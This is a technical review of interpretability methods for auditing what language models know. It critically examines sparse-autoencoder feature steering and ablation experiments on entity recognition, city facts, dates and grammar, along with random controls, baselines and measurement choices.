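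Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked four chat models about invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest, declined to answer every time. Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40% of the time and Gemma 2 2B about 30%, and Gemma 2 9B also tended to make something up. Across model families, training evidently matters more than size for whether a model declines.

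Their two Gemma models allow a comparison within a family. In each model, Galeone and colleagues computed the cosine between a direction that separates real from invented entities and a direction that promotes refusals. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.13 in Gemma 2 9B, so the angle between the directions hardly changed. But the larger model was resistant to the steering that had worked on the smaller one. Galeone and colleagues do not report comparable steering figures for the larger model, and their analysis found that the cosine does not predict how easily a behaviour can be steered. The difference is worth following up, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

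### Similar features in other models

Galeone and colleagues also found a feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B that was active on 88% of their invented entities and on none of the real ones. Multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change the model's refusals, so the feature was associated with invented entities but did not control refusal. This does not refute the original steering result, because that result involved a different feature and this one sits so late in the model that only a few layers remain to act on it.

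They had more success with a mixture of directions. Turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 plausible-sounding invented facts, but it also caused one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. In a preliminary run with 20 invented entities, however, the refusal rate was between 80% and 90% at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so it's unclear how much the detecting direction contributes to the mixture's effect.

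Researchers at Anthropic intervened on comparable features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Their analysis suggests that this model declines to answer by default. Its "can't answer" features are active in any conversation unless features for known entities and known answers suppress them. The model does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, but when the researchers boosted the known-answer features on a question about which sport he plays, it named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features on the same question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the unknown-name features on the Jordan question did not make it decline to answer.

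That failure fits with Gemma's low installation strengths. If recognition works by suppressing a default, an extra signal of unfamiliarity in a question about a famous name leaves the suppression in place. The parallel is only suggestive, because the Haiku experiments used a different kind of dictionary and a handful of prompts. Their edits also had to be large compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, so Che and Li's objection to steering applies here too.

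In one of the Haiku cases, the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Features for known answers were weakly active on this prompt, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It seems that recognising the name was enough to activate these features. An auditor who took their activity as proof that Haiku knew the answer would have been wrong.

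The largest model audited this way is Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) found a feature in this model that ranks known and unknown entities correctly about 81% of the time, a rate between those of the two Gemma features. Steering with it had no effect on whether the model refused when it should. Ablating the top 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of ablating 200 random features.

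The ablation beat a random control, the usual standard for success, but it made the model confabulate and did not improve its sense of what it knows. Vicentino found that on known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to zero. Because the model answered only 8% correctly on supposedly known entities before the ablation, the fall to zero shows little about recall. The results also don't show that the model's size caused single-feature steering to fail, since the model, its training for step-by-step reasoning and the type of dictionary all differ from those in the Gemma experiments.

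### A defence of the original reading

A defender of Ferrando and colleagues would start with the edited weights, where removing the unknown-entity direction from every matrix sharply reduced abstention without pushing any value above its natural range. Che and Li's removal changes only one token in one layer, and their own refusal direction shows how much such a narrow edit can miss. Setting the refusal direction at one token to its value on ordinary prompts lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. If the unfamiliarity signal is also present at many tokens, a removal strength of 0.07 is about what one would expect even from a feature that the model relies on.

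The defender can also point out that the intervals are wide. With 148 pairs, Che and Li cannot rule out that the unknown-entity feature carries a third of the natural contrast, which would be a lot for one entry in a dictionary of thousands. The dense direction's removal strength of 0.61 also supports the broader idea that Gemma registers whether it recognises a name and that this affects whether it answers.

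This defends the broader idea well, but the feature less well. Ferrando and colleagues compared their steering with random features, but they report no such control for the weight edit, so it is unclear how much abstention would fall after removing some other direction from every matrix. The unknown-entity direction also overlaps with the directions of other features, so the edit disturbs them all. In the alias test, the upper end of the interval for the known-entity feature is 1.6 points, while the full residual vector recovers 10.6. Sample size doesn't explain this gap, but the test measures accuracy, so it leaves open what part the unknown-entity feature plays in abstention.

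Setting the unknown-entity feature to the values it takes on known entities, at every token from the name to the end of the prompt, could settle most of this. The experiment would need random features as a control and several times as many pairs. If abstention then fell by a large part of the natural contrast, much of the feature's original reputation would be justified. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Che and Li report this experiment.

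## Facts about cities and rules of grammar: does the intervention hit only its target?

The features for familiar and unfamiliar names affect whether a model answers, but they don't show which facts it has stored. Facts about cities allow a stricter test. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, the auditor can then ask which continent Paris is on, what language people speak there and where Toronto is. If those answers change too, the edit has affected more than the model's knowledge of which country Paris is in. Specificity is the degree to which an edit changes the targeted knowledge and leaves other knowledge alone.

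### Changing the country and keeping the continent

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built the test that most researchers now use for this. It covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each (country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent), as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Researchers first drop the facts that the model gets wrong. They then run the model on a question about one city, say Paris, and patch some features at the last token of its name with the values those features take in a sentence about another city, say Tokyo. When the target is the country, the scoring is:

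cause = share of questions about the country that now get Tokyo's answer

isolation = share of questions about other attributes that still get Paris's answer, averaged over those attributes

score = (cause + isolation) / 2

An edit that does nothing scores about zero on cause and 100% on isolation, while replacing the whole vector roughly reverses those scores. Either way the average is near 50%, so an average score means little unless it is well above that. In Llama 2 7B, the sparse autoencoder that Huang and colleagues trained averaged 48.6% on entities held out from training. Their best supervised method, which learns directions from examples of the desired edits, averaged 60.1%. The autoencoder was at a disadvantage because they used a classifier to choose its features by association rather than by the effects of editing them.

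An edit to one fact may change another because the model infers the second from the first, and not because the edit was clumsy. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, a model that infers the continent from the country should answer "Asia". Huang and colleagues found that none of their five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, in Llama 2 7B, although language and continent could be separated. So when an edit to a city's country also changes its language, the auditor may have learned something about how the model organises its knowledge.

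### GPT-2 small, and a base rate in the results

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran the city test on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model is poor at geography, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only the 40 single-token cities whose country and continent it got right. They compared four public dictionaries with supervised directions and with neurons, which here are the plain coordinates of the residual vector. For each, they trained a mask, a set of on–off switches that selects which features to copy from the other city. The table gives their results at layer 1 for edits meant to change the country but keep the continent.

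| What the mask selects from | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI dictionary | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Apollo dictionary, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo dictionary, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom dictionary | 49% | 36% | 43% |

Only the OpenAI dictionary performed about as well as the neurons. The others did worse partly because these experiments replaced the original vector with its reconstruction. With the Bloom dictionary, GPT-2 lost almost half of its knowledge of the cities before any features were swapped.

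The neurons' 71% is weak evidence that they separate a city's country from its continent. The 1,600 edits to the country correspond to every ordered pair of 40 cities, and in many pairs both cities are on the same continent, so the correct continent is the same whatever the edit does. The results suggest that this is true of roughly 47% of the pairs, though Chaudhary and Geiger don't give a figure. If that estimate is right, replacing the entire vector would change the country every time and keep the continent 47% of the time, for an average of 73.5%. The mask for neurons nearly does this, replacing 89% of them. For the opposite task, changing the continent and keeping the country, the mask replaces only 12% of the neurons and scores 72%, about what leaving the vector alone would score. If the estimate is roughly right, then, neither the neurons nor the best dictionary separated the two facts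 to any useful extent.

The supervised directions clearly separated the country from the continent. GPT-2 small therefore represents the two in different directions at this point in the model, and the dictionaries failed to isolate them. However, the training and test pairs drew on the same 40 cities, so the directions may partly fit those cities rather than cities in general.

### Newer dictionaries and a random control

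These results are now mainly of historical interest. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes the RAVEL test, and researchers usually run it on Gemma 2 2B. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 features. The average overall score was 0.706 and the average cause score was 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.736. An edit that replaces everything or nothing could not do well on both cause and isolation, so this is a real improvement on the pattern in GPT-2.

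Later work has not changed the score much. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for a newly trained dictionary on the same model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. If the score measured how well a dictionary had learned the model's concepts, training on a hundred times as much text should have raised it.

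A possible explanation comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries with some parts frozen at random values. Ordinary dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on the city test at the higher activity levels they tried. Dictionaries whose feature directions had to stay close to a random starting point did as well or better, reaching 0.78. Dictionaries with entirely random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62.

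Training can still change a direction substantially while keeping it "close to" its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, a lot of freedom in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The entirely random directions are a cleaner control, and ordinary dictionaries beat them by ten points or more. Still, most of the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 requires only a large set of unlearned candidate directions and a mask trained to choose among them.

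The masks also tend to be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), masks trained on the RAVEL facts selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the type of dictionary. A good score is therefore evidence that the residual stream holds country information that edits can partly separate from other facts. It doesn't identify a "country feature", and a random dictionary can provide much of the same evidence.

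### Groups of features for countries and relations

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of features without training a mask. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three worked examples, and kept the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After they removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, the remaining linked features formed separate clusters, which they call components.

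Some components corresponded to a country and others to a relation such as "capital" or "currency". The country components usually began in the first layer, and the relation components were concentrated in the later ones. The unedited model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the China component was ablated, the top answers were Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin, all capitals, but of other countries. When the capital component was ablated instead, the top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", each with a probability of 12% or less.

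Deng and colleagues then ablated the component for China and amplified the one for Nigeria. When asked for the main language of China, the model answered "English", Nigeria's official language. The next most likely answers were Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, also Nigerian languages. They could also change the country and the relation together. When they amplified the components for Nigeria and "capital", the model answered a question about China's currency with "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria.

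| Task in Gemma 2 2B | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The composed answers are the most informative part of this experiment. Deng and colleagues defined the Nigeria component as the features common to the prompts about its capital, currency and language, which should exclude any feature that only promotes the word "Abuja". So the edit probably specifies the country and the relation for the later layers, and the model still has to retrieve the capital. This supports the claim that the component identifies the country. It does not show that the component stores the fact that Abuja is the capital, and ablating the component would not be evidence that the model had lost that fact.

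Using only the most influential feature for each country and relation lowered the success rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. An auditor working with single features would have reached the right general conclusion but underestimated how much the model's answers depend on these signals.

To test specificity, Deng and colleagues ablated components from one task and measured accuracy on all three, excluding the questions that the ablation targeted. Ablating the country-fact components left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Ablating the verb components lowered accuracy from 100% on each task to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. The results are therefore good evidence of a separate module for country facts, but poor evidence of one for verbs.

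Two choices probably inflate the success rates. The researchers picked the components by hand, partly based on what ablating them did, and they chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate. In the country task, for example, changing the strength for a country component from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered success from 96% to 54%. They also replaced the activations at each edited layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, which drops the error term. The high accuracy on unrelated questions is more impressive because it held up despite this added disturbance.

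Deng and colleagues repeated the country task on Gemma 2 9B and got 93%, 97% and 92%, so the method works at both sizes for ten well-known countries. Despite the high average, the larger model had one odd failure. Attempts to make it name the Russian currency in answer to a question about a different country and relation succeeded only 11% of the time.

### Facts that depend on the date

Some facts, such as who is president, depend on the year. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) looks for features that handle dates in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of one of the model's processing blocks from its input. In Gemma, it finds 31 features, in layers 4 to 7, that were active on the year in every dated prompt examined.

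They call the main experiment an ablation, but instead of setting the features to zero, they replace each activation n with −2(1 + n), so 3 becomes −8. Natural activations of these features are not negative, so the edit is closer to steering hard in the opposite direction, and Che and Li's objection to unnatural values applies.

The results do pass a random-feature control. For questions that named the year 2020, the overlap between Gemma's answers and the expected ones (the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.908 before the edit. Editing the 31 date features reduced it to 0.381, while the same edit to 31 arbitrary features reduced it to 0.736. Across the five years tested, editing the date features lowered the score by 0.41 to 0.62, compared with 0.09 to 0.17 for the arbitrary features. Only the edit to the date features made the model switch from favouring the answer for the stated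 year to favouring the answer it would give to an undated question.

But the edit disrupted Gemma's recall as well as its handling of dates. Its score of 0.381 was below the 0.514 that Govindan and colleagues give as the reference for undated answers, and answers that were right for neither version of the question became more likely. Trying to make Gemma answer for a particular year worked less well. Amplifying about 40 features specific to 2020 raised the score for that year only from 0.071 to 0.177, about a third of the way to the 0.351 that marked full success. For 2024, amplification made almost no difference.

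The three models differed most in the side effects. Editing the date features had no overall effect on arithmetic and common-sense questions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but a large effect in Qwen3-4B. Govindan and colleagues expect larger models to have more specialised date features, because they have more room for them. The edit was least specific in Qwen, the largest of the three, which doesn't fit that expectation but doesn't refute it. The transcoders reproduced Qwen's computation much less well than Gemma's (a score of 0.46 against 0.73), so the side effects may be due to worse features rather than to how Qwen itself organises dates.

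### Do models have features for broken rules?

Grammar makes it easy to build close comparisons. "These dogs bark" and "These dogs barks" differ in one word, and the second breaks one rule, so an auditor can test whether a feature responds to the violation or to the sentence in general. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) used such pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena, to test six models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5 9B, at four layers each.

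For every feature, they computed its average activation on the ungrammatical sentences minus its average on the grammatical ones. They ablated the highest-ranked features together (15 of them in GPT-2) and compared the result with ablating an equal number of random features. If the chosen features really detect violations and lower the model's opinion of the sentence, three things should hold in the same layer:

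- **Effect on violations.** Ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than the random ablation.
- **Stability of well-formed sentences.** The average log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and the change does not differ significantly from that under the random ablation.
- **Preference for violations.** After ablation, the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentence minus that of the grammatical one is positive on average, and larger than under the random ablation.

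The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena passed in at least one layer. The first number includes only those that also passed a significance test, with a threshold of 0.00025 to correct for the number of layers. The number in brackets is the total without the significance requirement.

| Model | Effect on violations | Stability | Preference | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 (11) | 6 (6) | 5 (10) | 1 (2) |
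| Gemma 3 270M | 13 (13) | 0 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 (13) | 1 (2) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 (8) | 4 (4) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 (10) | 0 (1) | 4 (8) | 0 (1) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 (6) | 1 (2) | 3 (9) | 0 (1) |

Judged only by their effect on violations, the interventions succeed for all 13 phenomena in two of the models. Judged by all three criteria, they succeed for only one phenomenon in one model. Even that success is doubtful, because Hardy and Padó also give a breakdown for GPT-2 that uses the layer meeting the most criteria for each phenomenon, and no phenomenon in it passes the stability test.

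The preference criterion is flawed because its formula, as written, compares the two sentences after ablation and ignores how they compared before. For agreement between determiner and noun ("this dog", not "this dogs") in GPT-2, ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and of grammatical ones by only 0.046, while the random ablation changed them by 0.025 and 0.018. The chosen features affect ungrammatical sentences about four times as much, which is the desired result, but the phenomenon fails the criterion because the model still prefers the grammatical sentence. In contrast, the same breakdown implies that in seven of the 13 phenomena GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical sentences a higher log-probability on average before any edit, so the difference the criterion measures is already positive.

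A fairer measure would subtract the change in the grammatical sentence from the change in the ungrammatical one. For GPT-2, this gives 0.14 for determiner–noun agreement but only 0.03 for subject–verb agreement, where ablation raised the figures for both kinds of sentence by similar amounts. The strict significance threshold makes two of the criteria harder to pass, but it makes the stability criterion's requirement of no significant difference easier to meet.

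These results still don't support the idea of a feature that detects only violations, because the features that Hardy and Padó found lean towards violations in some phenomena and also affect ordinary sentences. The results also don't show that the models lack grammatical knowledge, since all six preferred the grammatical sentence in 74% to 80% of pairs. The negative result applies to features chosen by their average activation, which is a weak guide to what an ablation will do. The 147 agreement features in Pythia-70M, which earlier researchers selected by their contribution to the verb choice, did far better.

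### The more generous test in LinguaLens

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, drew a much more positive conclusion from similar interventions, describing their work as strong evidence that language models "possess genuine linguistic knowledge". They built sentence pairs for 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese, such as the past tense, similes and politeness. For each phenomenon, they ranked the dictionary features of Llama 3.1 8B by how reliably they switched on and off with it. For a handful of phenomena, they then set selected features to 10 or 0, had the model write text, and asked GPT-4o whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. As a control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen features in the same layer.

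| Phenomenon | Increased after setting to 10 (random) | Decreased after setting to 0 (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) |
| Linking verbs | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) |
| Causality | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) |
| Simile | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) |
| Politeness | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) |

Raising the features beat the control every time, but setting them to zero had a clear effect only for politeness. Each experiment had 50 runs, so the four-point gap for the past tense amounts to two runs. For similes, the random features did slightly better than the chosen ones. Jing and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all their features have clear causal effects. They suggest that other features compensate when one is missing. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for a feature the model doesn't use.

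The random control also shows that GPT-4o's judgments partly reflect general damage, because ablating features unrelated to similes made similes less prominent in 52% of cases. The main experiments don't test whether a politeness edit also changes a text's facts, grammar or fluency, so they can't establish specificity, but they show that some features can push Llama's writing towards a recognisable style. Most of the evidence on whether Llama knows what a simile is comes from its ordinary behaviour, such as writing one on request.

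Jing et al. and Hardy and Padó disagree more about the conclusion than about the evidence. In both studies, editing the chosen features usually had more effect than editing random ones. The negative conclusion comes from also checking what happened to sentences that should not have changed.

### When "French" is nearly always right

Random features don't protect an auditor against an answer that is right too often. An informal pilot on Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how large this problem can be. The pilot read facts from the model's internal state instead of intervening on it, but the scoring problem is the same. A method proposed each person's native language, and a gate accepted the proposal only if a large database of facts supported it by at least two independent routes that did not use the recorded language. All 55 accepted answers were correct.

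Most of the method's apparent accuracy came from the gate and the distribution of answers, and very little of it depended on the model. It is therefore weak evidence that the method had found the model's knowledge of native languages. Proposing "French" for every person got 63 answers through the same gate, and 88.9% of them were correct. The gate let "French" through mainly for people with other connections to France, and most such people do speak French.

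The same check is easy to apply to interventions. In the country task of Deng and colleagues, English is the listed language of three of the ten countries (Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the euro is the currency of three. An edit that made Gemma always answer "English" would therefore succeed on the language question for 30% of target countries. Their success rate for changing the country on that question was 96%, so a constant answer can't explain it. In the GPT-2 experiment, a constant answer could account for most of the result for continents.

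### Controls for a claim about one piece of knowledge

To claim that a set of features carries a model's knowledge of which country Paris is in, an auditor has to show that editing those features changes the answer to the one the edit predicts. If the new values came from Tokyo, the answer should become "Japan". A change to just any other answer isn't enough, because general damage can also stop the model from outputting "France". The edit should also work for cities that weren't used to choose the features. The auditor should report cause and isolation separately, next to the scores for an edit that does nothing, one that replaces the whole vector, and one that always produces the most common answer.

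A random control needs the same advantages as the features it is compared with. If the auditor trained a mask on the real dictionary, they should also train one on a random dictionary, as Korznikov and colleagues did. If the auditor tried many groups of features at twenty strengths and kept the best, they should compare it with the best of equally many random groups at the same strengths, with edits of similar size. In the Qwen pilot, 41 dictionary features seemed to pick out types of entity with at least 90% precision, but 23 random directions passed the same test. When the threshold was instead set by the best of 24,576 random directions, one for each feature in the dictionary, no dictionary feature passed.

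The hardest part is choosing what should stay the same. Toronto's country and the rules of arithmetic clearly should. The continent of Paris is less clear, because a model that consistently placed Paris in Japan would also place it in Asia. The auditor therefore has to decide before the experiment which facts are independent of the target and which follow from it, and test both kinds. If the edit moves Paris to Japan and the model then places it in Asia, while Toronto stays in Canada, the edit has probably changed something that the model uses as the country of Paris. If Toronto's country and Paris's continent both stay the same, the edit is more specific by RAVEL's scoring, but it may have changed only the model's answer to one kind of question.

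## When removing a feature changes nothing

If an auditor ablates a feature that seems to stand for some piece of knowledge and the model's answers stay the same, the model may still have that knowledge and use it. The auditor may have ablated the wrong feature or measured the effect at the wrong token, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. The one controlled comparison across sizes found that larger models compensate less, even though they have more components that could do so, and none of the studies below shows that they compensate more.

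### A feature that tracks failure without causing it

Researchers often test interpretability methods on a task called indirect object identification. The prompt is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The model only needs to work out who did what in the sentence, without recalling any stored fact.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 such prompts, and it got 239 right. They then searched a dictionary of 24,576 features, at the input to layer 8, for features that were more active on the 61 failures. The clearest difference was in feature 17,491, which had an average activation of 10.3 on the failures and 0.2 on the successes. Its automatically generated label is about encryption keys. The prompts used eight objects, and the feature was active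 almost only when the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and on only 19 of the other 255.

This suggests that the word "keys" activates a concept from computer security, which disrupts the choice of name. To test this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature were causing the errors, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other prompts, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two (6.7% to 4.4%).

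GPT-2 small uses the information that the object is a set of keys, since naming a different object changes the failure rate by more than 80 percentage points. Ablating feature 17,491 at layer 8 doesn't remove that information, so an auditor who saw only the ablation might wrongly report that the model doesn't use it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harmful effect may already have occurred by layer 8, or that several features share the signal. Both explanations are plausible. By layer 8, eight layers of attention could have copied information from the word "keys" to other tokens, where the feature may not be active.

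The choice of feature was also partly luck. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the prompts with five different random seeds, the failure rate on keys stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. In the original run, these three had effect sizes of 2.90, 2.78 and 2.89, against 2.93 for feature 17,491, so slightly different prompts were enough to reorder them. An auditor who tests only the top feature is picking almost at random from a group of features that probably respond to the same word.

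The rest of the residual vector also contains the signal. Feature 17,491 alone separated failures from successes with a score of 0.839 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A classifier using the 100 highest-ranked features scored 0.927, and one using the plain residual vector scored 0.929. Testing features as a group can therefore give a very different result from testing one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablating nine selected features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

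GPT-2 small's wrong answers also don't establish that the model could no longer identify who received the keys. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as right only if its first word was the correct name. But "the" is a natural next word after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house", and a model that continued this way would fail even if it still scored Mary above John. Comparing the two names' scores would settle the question.

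### Why a strong correlate can have no effect

Guo and colleagues explain more generally why a feature's ranking poorly predicts the effect of removing it. In their example about Turkey, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature changed the output far more than ablating the first-ranked one, although the edit for the first-ranked feature was four times as long. The longer edit moved the residual vector a long way in a direction that barely affected the output, so its weak effect can't be attributed to too small an intervention.

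Neither feature supports the answer. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish", so that feature had been lowering it. On two more prompts from the same task, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature again had a larger effect than ablating the other one, though both effects were smaller than for Turkey. Even ablating the ten highest-ranked features together lowered the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.334. If the auditor used these results to test whether Gemma 2 9B knows what people speak in Turkey, they would conclude that it doesn't, even though the model gives the right answer a probability of about a third.

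A small example shows how the extra term in their proof works. Suppose that on every prompt the auditor collected, the first coordinate p of the residual vector varies but the second coordinate q is always 1. One model's output is p, and another's is p + 5(q − 1). The extra term, 5(q − 1), is zero on all these prompts, so the two models have identical activations, outputs and correlations. If the auditor then ablates a feature that writes the 1 into the second coordinate, the first model's output doesn't change, but the second's falls by 5.

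In general, let F(r) be the output for residual vector r, let r₀ be one natural vector, and let z be any direction at right angles to all the differences between natural vectors. Then

F′(r) = F(r) + z·(r − r₀)

matches F on all natural inputs, but an edit that moves the vector by u on average has an effect that differs by u·z. If u has any part outside the directions that the prompts explore, the auditor can choose z to make this difference any number, positive or negative.

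This result limits what an auditor can infer from watching a model run, but an auditor who has the weights can compute an edit's effect. How much the limit matters in practice also depends on the sample. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose vectors can differ in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands, so nearly every edit leaves the explored region. A larger and more varied sample would cover more directions.

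A feature can also mislead when the prompts vary along its direction. Guo and colleagues give an example with two coordinates that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but editing it doesn't change the output. An auditor who edits only the first coordinate gets a null result, even though the model uses the information in the second.

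Guo and colleagues compared the model's gradients with a linear fit, which they call a probe. The probe got the sign of an ablation's effect right in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than chance. It reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, and they counted this as a wrong sign. In GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the probe missed the effect in this way for about a third of the selected features. The low percentages therefore mostly reflect features whose effects come from earlier tokens. Averaging the scores over all tokens eliminated most of these misses, but the predictions still had the wrong sign for between 16% and 54% of the features, depending on the model and the type of average.

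Whether an audit finds an effect can depend on how it selects features. Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated them together on new prompts. The average effect was between 0.31 and 2.17 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, depending on the model. When they chose features by the size of the probe's coefficient instead, it was at most 0.03. They designed this comparison after seeing their main results, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Gradients describe small changes, however, and for most features their predictions failed when steering pushed the feature to five times its highest natural value.

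### The token at which the auditor measures

The two audits above ablated features at all or nearly all the tokens of a prompt. Many studies instead choose one token per feature, usually the one where it is most active. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that the choice of token can matter more than the choice of feature. The basic measurement subtracts the feature's contribution at one token and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

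A feature's most active token depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Noël trained six dictionaries for each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. Each set of six started from the same point, with one training choice changed at a time, so that a given feature would mean much the same thing in all six. On 384 passages of text, a feature's most active token was the same in two dictionaries only 13.9% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Picking at random among the tokens where the feature is active would give 3.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

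The disagreement extends beyond these small, lightly trained dictionaries. Noël also matched features across six dictionaries that Google released for Gemma 2 2B, and pairs of dictionaries agreed on the token for 30% to 48% of the matched features. Even for features that two dictionaries encode almost identically, agreement reached only 60%.

To see how this affects measured effects, Noël split the variation in those effects into parts. Differences between dictionaries in the importance of the same feature made up 7.6% of the variation in Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% in Gemma 3 1B when each dictionary was tested on its own top tokens, but 0.0% and 2.4% when all six were tested on the same tokens. A second way of choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B, so the size of the reduction in that model is less certain. Variation between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary was by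 far the largest part, at 67.4%.

A feature that seems inert at one token may therefore have a substantial effect at another, and an auditor has no obvious way to predict where. Noël found that a token's position in the text and how active the feature was explained only 0.5% of the variation between tokens. As the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, the dictionaries' agreement on a token in Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because each feature had more tokens to be active on.

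The result of a knowledge audit also depends on the token where the auditor reads the output. In a prompt that asks for the director of *12 Angry Men*, the title comes several tokens before the model has to name the director. Ablating a feature at the title may barely change the prediction for the next word but still change the answer at the end of the prompt. A null result in the next-token predictions at the title would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the model can recall the director.

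Removing a feature may also have little effect because the edit is small. Ablating a strongly active feature moves the residual vector further than ablating a weakly active one, and in Noël's data the typical edit was about four times as long for the most frequently active features as for the rarest. In one comparison, the rarest features of a trained dictionary had about 0.7 times the effect of similar features in a partly random dictionary, but the ratio rose to 1.7 after Noël divided each effect by the length of the edit.

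Noël's evidence comes only from Gemma models. The comparison at shared tokens also had to leave out features that were never active at the same place in all six dictionaries, which made up 45% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 65% in Gemma 3 1B. These features varied most in which tokens activated them most strongly, so the published figures probably understate the problem.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

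Ablating the right feature at the right token can still leave the answer almost unchanged if later layers compensate for the ablation. Researchers describe this by separating two effects. Let Y be the output, such as the logit of the correct answer, and let an intervention change one component's value from z to z′.

direct effect = Y(z′, all other components as before) − Y(z, all other components as before)

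total effect = Y(z′, later components recomputed) − Y(z, all other components as before)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. The direct effect covers only what the component adds to the model's output, so it isn't a better measure of importance in general. A component in an early layer may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers use its output.

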